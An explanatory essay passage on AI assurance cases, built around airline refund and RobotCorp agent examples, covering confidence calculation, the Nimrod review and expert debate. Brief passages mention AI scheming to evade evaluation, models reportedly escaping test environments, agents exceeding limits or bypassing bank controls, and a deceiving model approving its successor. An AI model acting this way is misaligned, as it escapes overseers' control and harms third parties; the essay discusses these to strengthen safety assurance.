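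Barrett and colleagues also want managers to prove that they understand a case before they approve it. In one test, an expert plants an error in the case and sees whether the manager finds it. In another, the expert changes an assumption and asks the manager to predict which claims fail. The team designed these tests but did not run them. While writing them, members found gaps in their own understanding of the case, even though they had built it. All of this evidence comes from the team trying its own method on an imaginary company, so it shows that the method is workable but not that it leads to safer decisions.

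### What this means for an autonomy level

DeepMind's case did not specify an autonomy level, but it relied on the assumption that people would oversee the model, so nobody can use it to justify removing those people. The airline could easily misuse its supplier's documents in the same way. If the supplier argues that the model is safe because staff check its work, that argument may support running the refund agent at L4, but not moving it to L5.

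RobotCorp's case connects autonomy to evidence more directly. After any change to the model version, the surrounding software or the permissions, the agent may still propose code, but it must pass the tests again before it may add code to the product. The value of E would also apply only to the checks in place when the company measured it. If RobotCorp dropped the two human reviewers, it would have to measure E again.

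The airline could also copy the rule about withholding the agent's explanation. A clerk who works out the refund before seeing the agent's figure is less likely to accept an incorrect figure, though each case would take longer.

A customer could do much less of this work alone if developers supplied safety cases that treat their models as components. Barrett and colleagues want these to include conditions of use, known failure modes, and test results in a form customers can use. Parts suppliers under IEC 61508 already provide a safety manual with similar information, but frontier model developers currently offer no equivalent.

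### Whether review can keep pace with releases

DeepMind's case was meant to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors within four months. The review came out almost a year after the case, when DeepMind had already published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) on a newer model. The old argument may not apply to newer models, because Gemini 3.1 reportedly showed more scheming-related reasoning than 2.5. A reader who mentions this finding in a comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* asks whether the newer model is less well aligned or just better at noticing opportunities.

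Developers can also publish safety documents late. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking a public commitment by delaying its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked its models.

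Review could take less than four person-months. Many of the problems were obvious when the team first read the case, or at least once they had combined their notes. They then spent much of their time reconstructing things DeepMind could have provided, such as a description of the system. With closer contact, they could have sent the case back at once and asked for the missing parts. A short check of definitions and scope before the full review would probably save a lot of work.

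Language models might speed up review further. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, had four models review four assurance cases, for two car systems, a pump that delivers painkillers and a messaging server. They used four criteria and three styles of prompt, and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated every review from 1 (best) to 5. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and an example review, and 2.92 when the prompt included neither.

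The reviews contained useful criticism, but people still had to correct them. All four models sometimes invented problems or overlooked unsupported claims. In the pump's assurance case, two claims had the same label, G3. Only one lacked evidence, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both did. The models also graded the cases, and for most combinations of criterion and prompt they agreed with each other slightly less than chance would predict. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

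The most valuable part of the DeepMind review was thinking of CrowdStrike, which appears nowhere in DeepMind's argument. An ordinary program can find duplicate labels and unsupported claims, but it could not have made that connection. Current models may be able to, though even better ones may not. Even if they can, when one model drafts a safety case and another approves it, the manager who signs it may not understand it. Planted errors like those Barrett and colleagues used would be a good way to test whether the manager does.

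An organisation doesn't have to review new models as fast as developers release them, as long as it gives unreviewed versions less autonomy. RobotCorp could start using a new version on the day of its release, with the agent only proposing code. The airline's return to L4 for each new version works the same way. A slow review would then take up more of the clerks' time, and the pressure to finish it quickly would grow with the number of refunds waiting for approval.

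## Do assurance cases earn the confidence placed in them?

An assurance case can take experts months to write and review. There is no settled answer to how confident the manager who signs it should be in its conclusion, or to whether the case makes the agent any safer.

### Small doubts add up

The conclusion of the repaired refund argument is that the airline wrongly pays out at most 1,000 euros in any week. This conclusion depends on five premises: the weekly limit of 2,000 cases holds, the fare-rule database is correct, the gateway's 50-euro block works, each case leads to at most one unapproved payment, and at most 1 case in 100 goes wrong.

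Suppose the engineers are 95% sure of each of five premises. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. In the worst case, no two premises are ever false together, so the five doubts of 5% add up to 25% and the chance falls to 75%. If all the doubts had a single cause, so that the premises could only be false together, the chance would still be 95%.

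The 77% means there is a 23% chance that the argument has a false premise somewhere, not that the airline will exceed its limit in 23% of weeks. The conclusion could still be true even if a premise is false, since an error in the database might cost only 200 euros.

To be 95% sure of all five premises, the engineers would have to be about 99% sure of each. With a hundred premises, they would have to be about 99.95% sure of each, and few people can tell that level of confidence from 99.9%.

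### Ways to calculate confidence

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises treats them as independent, which they seldom are. For example, an error in the fare-rule database could make the agent pay wrong refunds and also make an audit approve them. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence in a diagram where arrows run from causes to effects and a table at each claim gives its probability for every combination of its causes.

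Suppose the database has a 95% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the claims "the agent pays correctly" and "the audit works" each have a 98% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 20% chance. Taken separately, each claim has about a 94% chance of being true, and multiplying the two gives 89% for both. The network gives 91% because it accounts for the claims' tendency to fail together. But a claim with five yes-or-no causes needs a table of 32 probabilities, and the engineers would have to guess most of them.

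Dempster–Shafer theory is designed to represent ignorance. A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none. A belief function distinguishes these cases by dividing one unit of belief among "true", "false" and "undecided". After three months without a complaint, the airline might assign 0.1 to "true", nothing to "false" and 0.9 to "undecided". Its belief in the claim is then 10%, but the claim's plausibility, the most that the evidence allows, is 100%.

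The theory's usual rule for combining evidence can give badly wrong answers when sources disagree. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave a well-known counter-example, adapted here to refunds. One engineer is 99% sure that the model caused a wrong payment and assigns the remaining 1% to the database. Another is 99% sure that the gateway caused it and also assigns 1% to the database. The rule discards every combination in which the two conflict, so it concludes with certainty that the database was at fault.

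*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a 2025 paper by Barrett, Fox and colleagues, explains that in Assurance 2.0 a case gets a confidence figure only after its argument is sound and the team has dealt with the defeaters. The figure comes from either multiplying or adding up the doubts. This order is sensible because a calculation cannot reveal a hazard that the argument leaves out.

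In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway reviewed the published techniques. They found that researchers usually supported a technique with an example that gave a plausible answer, and seldom with an experiment or a study of past cases. They also showed that the techniques could give implausible answers. As a hypothetical example, a technique that averaged the confidence in ten hazards would report 89% if nine were at 99% and one that nobody had dealt with was at zero.

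Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to escape this criticism because it calculates confidence only for sound arguments and does so cautiously, but nobody has confirmed that it does. Multiplying also penalises detail, which is the opposite fault to averaging. If the team splits one premise at 95% into three more precise ones and again feels 95% sure of each, the calculated confidence falls to 86%, although the system is the same. Bloomfield and Rushby allow people to adjust the result by hand, but this brings back the subjective judgement that the calculation was meant to limit.

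### An argument about cyber misuse

Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on a published template for arguing that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so part of the template relies on noticing a new kind quickly and switching the system off. They expanded this part into the claim that the whole response takes at most seven days, and assigned it illustrative probabilities:

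| Step in the response | Claim, given the evidence | Side-claim that the evidence is relevant | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The company revises its safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The company takes the system offline within one more day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A seventh number, 0.8, is for the side-claim that the steps follow each other without delay. Multiplying all seven numbers gives 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the cautious method gives a negative result, which counts as zero. The paper states that doubts add up exactly when they are independent, but the correct condition is that no two can be true together. To reach 95% by either method, each of the seven numbers would have to be about 99.3%, and this is only a fragment of a much larger case.

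They also looked for a repeatable way to get the numbers. In the Delphi method, a panel of experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and estimate again until they roughly agree. Here, 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, served as the panel and played 40 roles, such as economist and futurist. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. It then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was justified. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The eighth defeater, that a model might scheme to get past the fine-tuning meant to reveal its abilities, was put at 19%.

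Ten repetitions gave nearly the same figures, but those figures can still be wrong, because fifty copies of one model share the same blind spots whatever job titles they are given. The forecasting questions had answers to check against, but there is no date by which anyone will know whether a doubt such as "developers have an incentive not to shut the system down" was correct. A newer model would probably forecast better, but it would still have this problem.

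Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for every doubt that remains. One remaining doubt was that monitoring might miss a new kind of attack, and nobody can estimate the harm from an attack that nobody has imagined. The method also doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be or how much overall confidence is enough.

Practitioners are sceptical of numerical confidence too. The paper cites interviews with 19 of them, in which 13 viewed it negatively and only one positively. That person had used Bayesian networks and found the experts' estimates useful.

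The numbers are more useful for deciding where work is needed. In the cyber example, settling the doubt about detection would raise the result from 0.17 to 0.25, while settling the doubt about whether managers would switch the system off would raise it only to 0.20. A team could reasonably start with detection, even if it believed none of the three figures. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the results for such comparisons.

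They also suggest that anyone who wants a probability should put it in the claim itself, as RobotCorp did with its target of 1 in 10,000. The team must then justify the figure with data and design. But the argument for the figure can be wrong. Suppose RobotCorp's managers are 95% sure the argument is right, and think the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were wrong. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,700. Most of that risk comes from doubt about the argument, so at some point reviewing the argument better reduces the risk more than setting a more ambitious target.

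### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably reached a very hot air duct in a bay beside a fuel tank. The aircraft had a safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier.

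Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, examined that safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The analysts who prepared the case had listed the danger of fuel near the hot duct but treated a leak as improbable, even though the fleet had averaged about 40 fuel leaks a year. When BAE Systems presented the work as complete, about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the defence company that was supposed to provide independent advice, supported the result without checking it properly.

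Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. People who assume a system is already safe see its safety case as paperwork. The airline could easily adopt the same attitude after a year of refunds without a complaint.

The safety case was the best chance to find the danger, though it did not cause the accident, since the duct had been there for decades. It also produced a document that seemed to show somebody had looked. Haddon-Cave concluded that the British system had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. He did not recommend abolishing it, but he wanted shorter documents, written as far as possible by the people who run the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

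The name "risk case" did not catch on. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal that AI companies write risk cases alongside safety cases, because the risk case was meant to replace the safety case.

### Arguing that a system is unsafe

Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of finding hazards, made a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People tend to notice and believe evidence for whatever they are trying to show, so an engineer whose task is to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to think so. Leveson argues that safety engineering is useful because it assumes the system is dangerous and looks for the ways it could do harm, and that an assurance case should likewise try to show that the system is unsafe.

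The refund agent shows how the bias could work without dishonesty. An engineer who wants to support the claim that "the gateway blocks every unapproved refund above 50 euros" will naturally test it with 500 refunds above 50 euros. An engineer trying to take money from the airline will instead try two refunds of 40 euros, because each is below the limit.

Defeaters and counter-cases are the main reply to Leveson. Barrett, Fox and colleagues accept that developers will argue for their own product, and compare them to a defence lawyer, whose bias does little harm because a prosecutor is biased the other way. They propose that the team first attack its own argument, for example by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not work on the case, and outsiders, would then look for further doubts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite an outside review of an American missile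 defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One person involved thought it helped that the reviewers had not set out to confirm that the system was safe.

Comparing the review of an assurance case to a court is a little generous. A prosecutor can demand documents, doesn't work for the defendant, and argues before a judge. A reviewer of an AI company may have to guess at whatever the company has not published, as DeepMind's reviewers did. In the Nimrod case, the opponent was only nominal, and its additional signature made things worse.

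When a search finds no problems, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. The AI Security Institute therefore wants a positive argument that the search was reliable, for instance that the people attacking a system's safeguards were capable enough and had a good reason to succeed. The airline could pay its testers for each wrong refund they obtain. If skilled testers paid this way obtained none in a month, that would be much stronger evidence than a statement that reviewers had raised no concerns.

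Barrett, Fox and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should increase a team's confidence or only restore it to its level before anyone raised the doubt. Confidence should probably rise a little if the investigation could have confirmed the doubt, but not if the team would have dismissed the doubt whatever it found, because then the team has learned nothing.

### How much evidence there is that safety cases work

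There is not much evidence that assurance cases earn the confidence placed in them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* supports the method but, in a passage quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, finds "little empirical evidence" of its efficacy. It adds that such evidence is hard to produce, and that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Their opinion is some evidence, but people who write safety cases for a living are not neutral, and they rarely see what would have happened without one.

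We also can't tell from an industry's history whether assurance cases deserve the confidence placed in them. British offshore operators have had to write safety cases since 1992, a requirement introduced after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The industry also got a new safety regulator and changed its equipment and working practices after the fire, so even a large fall in accidents wouldn't show how much the safety cases had helped.

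Evidence from individual examples is mixed. The missile review found a serious fault, whereas the Nimrod safety case missed one. Writing the RobotCorp case led to a more restricted agent, but this was only an exercise.

Researchers could run a controlled experiment by planting faults in an agent and giving it to several teams. Half the teams would write an assurance case, while the others would spend the same time on testing and hazard analysis. The number of faults each group found would be better evidence than anything available now. The experiment would also separate the benefit of writing the argument from the benefit of having people think about safety, which the existing stories mix together.

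### Finished models and the rest of their lives

Even if safety cases work in aviation and nuclear power, the documents that AI researchers call safety cases may be something else. Feakins and colleagues argue this about what they call "alignment safety cases", which AI companies and researchers have proposed for the most capable models. The usual argument is that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no unacceptable danger. Feakins and colleagues compare this with the safety case for a jet engine. Engineers test what happens when a bird hits the engine, but it is safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and the test is only one step in the argument.

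Researchers often justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their long use in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this history is irrelevant unless AI safety cases also use those industries' methods. If the AI version leaves out the decisions that were part of the original, the original's reputation is not a reason to trust it.

Feakins and colleagues also find that several proposals separate things that belong together. One would give a model's initial training its own safety case, and it implies that arguments from a company's culture and training are relevant only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest that these arguments matter more for more capable systems, because the more capable and opaque a system is, the more depends on the organisation running it.

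Their alternative follows each hazard through development, deployment and use. For a model that might help somebody make a chemical or biological weapon, the developer would begin with the training data, which contain relevant knowledge that nobody can remove completely. Training on human feedback would then discourage dangerous answers. Because this is imperfect, the developer might also train the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person would have to accept the remaining risk, including side effects of the human feedback, such as a model that flatters its users. The safety case records these decisions as the developer makes them.

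Writing the case early meets part of Leveson's objection, because the design can still be changed. If the airline discovers while building the agent that it can pay twice, it will change the gateway, but if it only writes the case a week before launch, everyone involved has a reason to call the problem minor.

But the comparison with an engine is imperfect, because engineers know much more about how a blade's shape and material affect what happens when it hits a bird than anyone knows about how a change in training data affects what a language model will do. The evidence that a training step worked therefore comes mostly from testing the model afterwards. Following a hazard from the beginning gives a developer more chances to reduce it, but each step still needs evidence, and much of that evidence will have the usual limits of testing. Feakins and colleagues' example combines published results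 from different projects, so it illustrates how such an argument could be structured but doesn't show that any real model would pass.

The airline also can't control its supplier's training. It can manage its own agent from first design to retirement, and ask the supplier for evidence about the rest.

### Whether AI companies will write them

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, which collects the views of several experts, reports that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts companies will produce the cases that matter most. These are high-assurance cases, which would have to show that a very capable model is extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A company would need security good enough to stop the best-equipped governments from stealing the model, and strong evidence that the model isn't scheming. Greenblatt thinks companies are unlikely to manage both within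 about four years. He also doubts that a company without such a case would slow down if its competitors didn't.

This is an objection to the plan more than to the method. A good kind of argument is no use if nobody can complete it in time and nobody stops when it fails. Buck Shlegeris, another researcher in the collection, makes a similar complaint about AI safety research in general. He thinks it concentrates too much on situations where companies or governments would accept costly safeguards.

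Greenblatt also raises the same worry as Leveson, apparently independently. He expects that writing a safety case would harm researchers' thinking because they would have to argue that a model is safe. He would rather they collected evidence about the risk. Feakins and colleagues answer that he is describing paper safety, and that a proper safety case consists largely of such evidence, gathered throughout development. They are right about what a safety case should be, but Greenblatt is predicting what a company in a hurry will write. The Nimrod case shows that even an established industry can produce a bad safety case without the pressure of a race.

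Joshua Clymer, who wrote one of the first papers on safety cases for AI, gives the strongest reply about how such cases affect researchers. He expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking, and gives an example from his own work. A model might turn against people so rarely that no evaluation catches it, and then pass on the reasoning that convinced it to every other copy. Developers may therefore need a mixture of models that don't all fail in the same way. Clymer saw this by trying to write a complete argument, and would have learned it even if nobody could finish one.

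But Clymer doesn't think AI companies should spend much effort on publishing safety cases now. He and Greenblatt prefer risk reports, in which a company describes the dangers it has found without having to prove that the model is safe. The idea is close to Haddon-Cave's risk case and is attractive for the same reason: nobody has to start by defending the product. The drawback is that a company has done all that was asked of it once it publishes a risk report, even an alarming one, whereas if it had to make a safety case and failed, it would in principle have no permission to go ahead.

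Clymer is more optimistic than most about the distant future. He thinks we could be more than 90% confident that a superintelligent system is safe, through a chain in which each trusted AI system checks a slightly more capable successor. With ten handovers, each must be about 99% reliable for the whole chain to reach 90%. If the first system is deceiving its evaluators, its approval of the second is worthless, and so are all later approvals.

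Most of this dispute is about catastrophes. The airline's decision is easier because it can leave its refund agent at L4 for another six months by paying some clerks' wages. Greenblatt's concern is still useful to the airline. He worries about researchers who build tests that could support a safety case but whose bad results wouldn't change what anyone does. Before the airline pays for a test, it could ask which result would keep the agent at L4. If no result would, the money is better spent on the gateway.

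### Where a very capable agent ends

All the replies so far assume that we can define what the case is about. Long (2026), writing from inside the University of York's safety assurance community, questions this in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system they are responsible for and its environment. If the boundary is too tight, nobody deals with the risks left outside it, and if it is too wide, the engineers have to answer for things they can't control. They then usually limit the case to an operational design domain and to the system's intended use, which leaves out deliberate misuse.

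Long argues that for a highly capable AI, these steps run into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, a field that tries to work out in theory what an agent is, what it means for it to have goals, and how to separate it from the world it acts in.

The boundary is fairly easy to draw for the refund agent. The model, its instructions, the gateway and the clerks are inside, and the passengers and their banks are outside. It is harder to draw for an agent that can write programs, rent servers and hire people online, because that agent might leave a program running after its task is over or give part of the job to another company's agent. If the server and the other agent are outside the boundary, the safety case leaves out some of what the agent does, but if they are inside, the agent's owner has to vouch for machines and people it has never heard of.

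Intended use also becomes unclear. Using an agent to attack a bank is misuse, while asking it to pay an invoice is intended use. An agent that is asked to pay an invoice and decides by itself to bypass the bank's controls fits neither category, because the user meant no harm but the agent behaves like an attacker towards the bank.

The BIG argument of Habli and colleagues is a partial answer because it covers the whole system instead of the model alone, but someone still has to define that system's boundary. It is more practical to build the boundary by giving the agent a short list of tools, no way to start other programs, and a fixed spending limit. Engineers can then describe what the agent can reach without a theory of agency. They still have to show that the limits hold, because Anthropic's models broke into real companies from test environments that people believed were closed.

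Long's objection still applies to an assurance case for a general-purpose agent without such limits. A team writing one may be unable to finish even the first part, the description of the system. It would then have no case for L5, but it would know this before deploying the agent.
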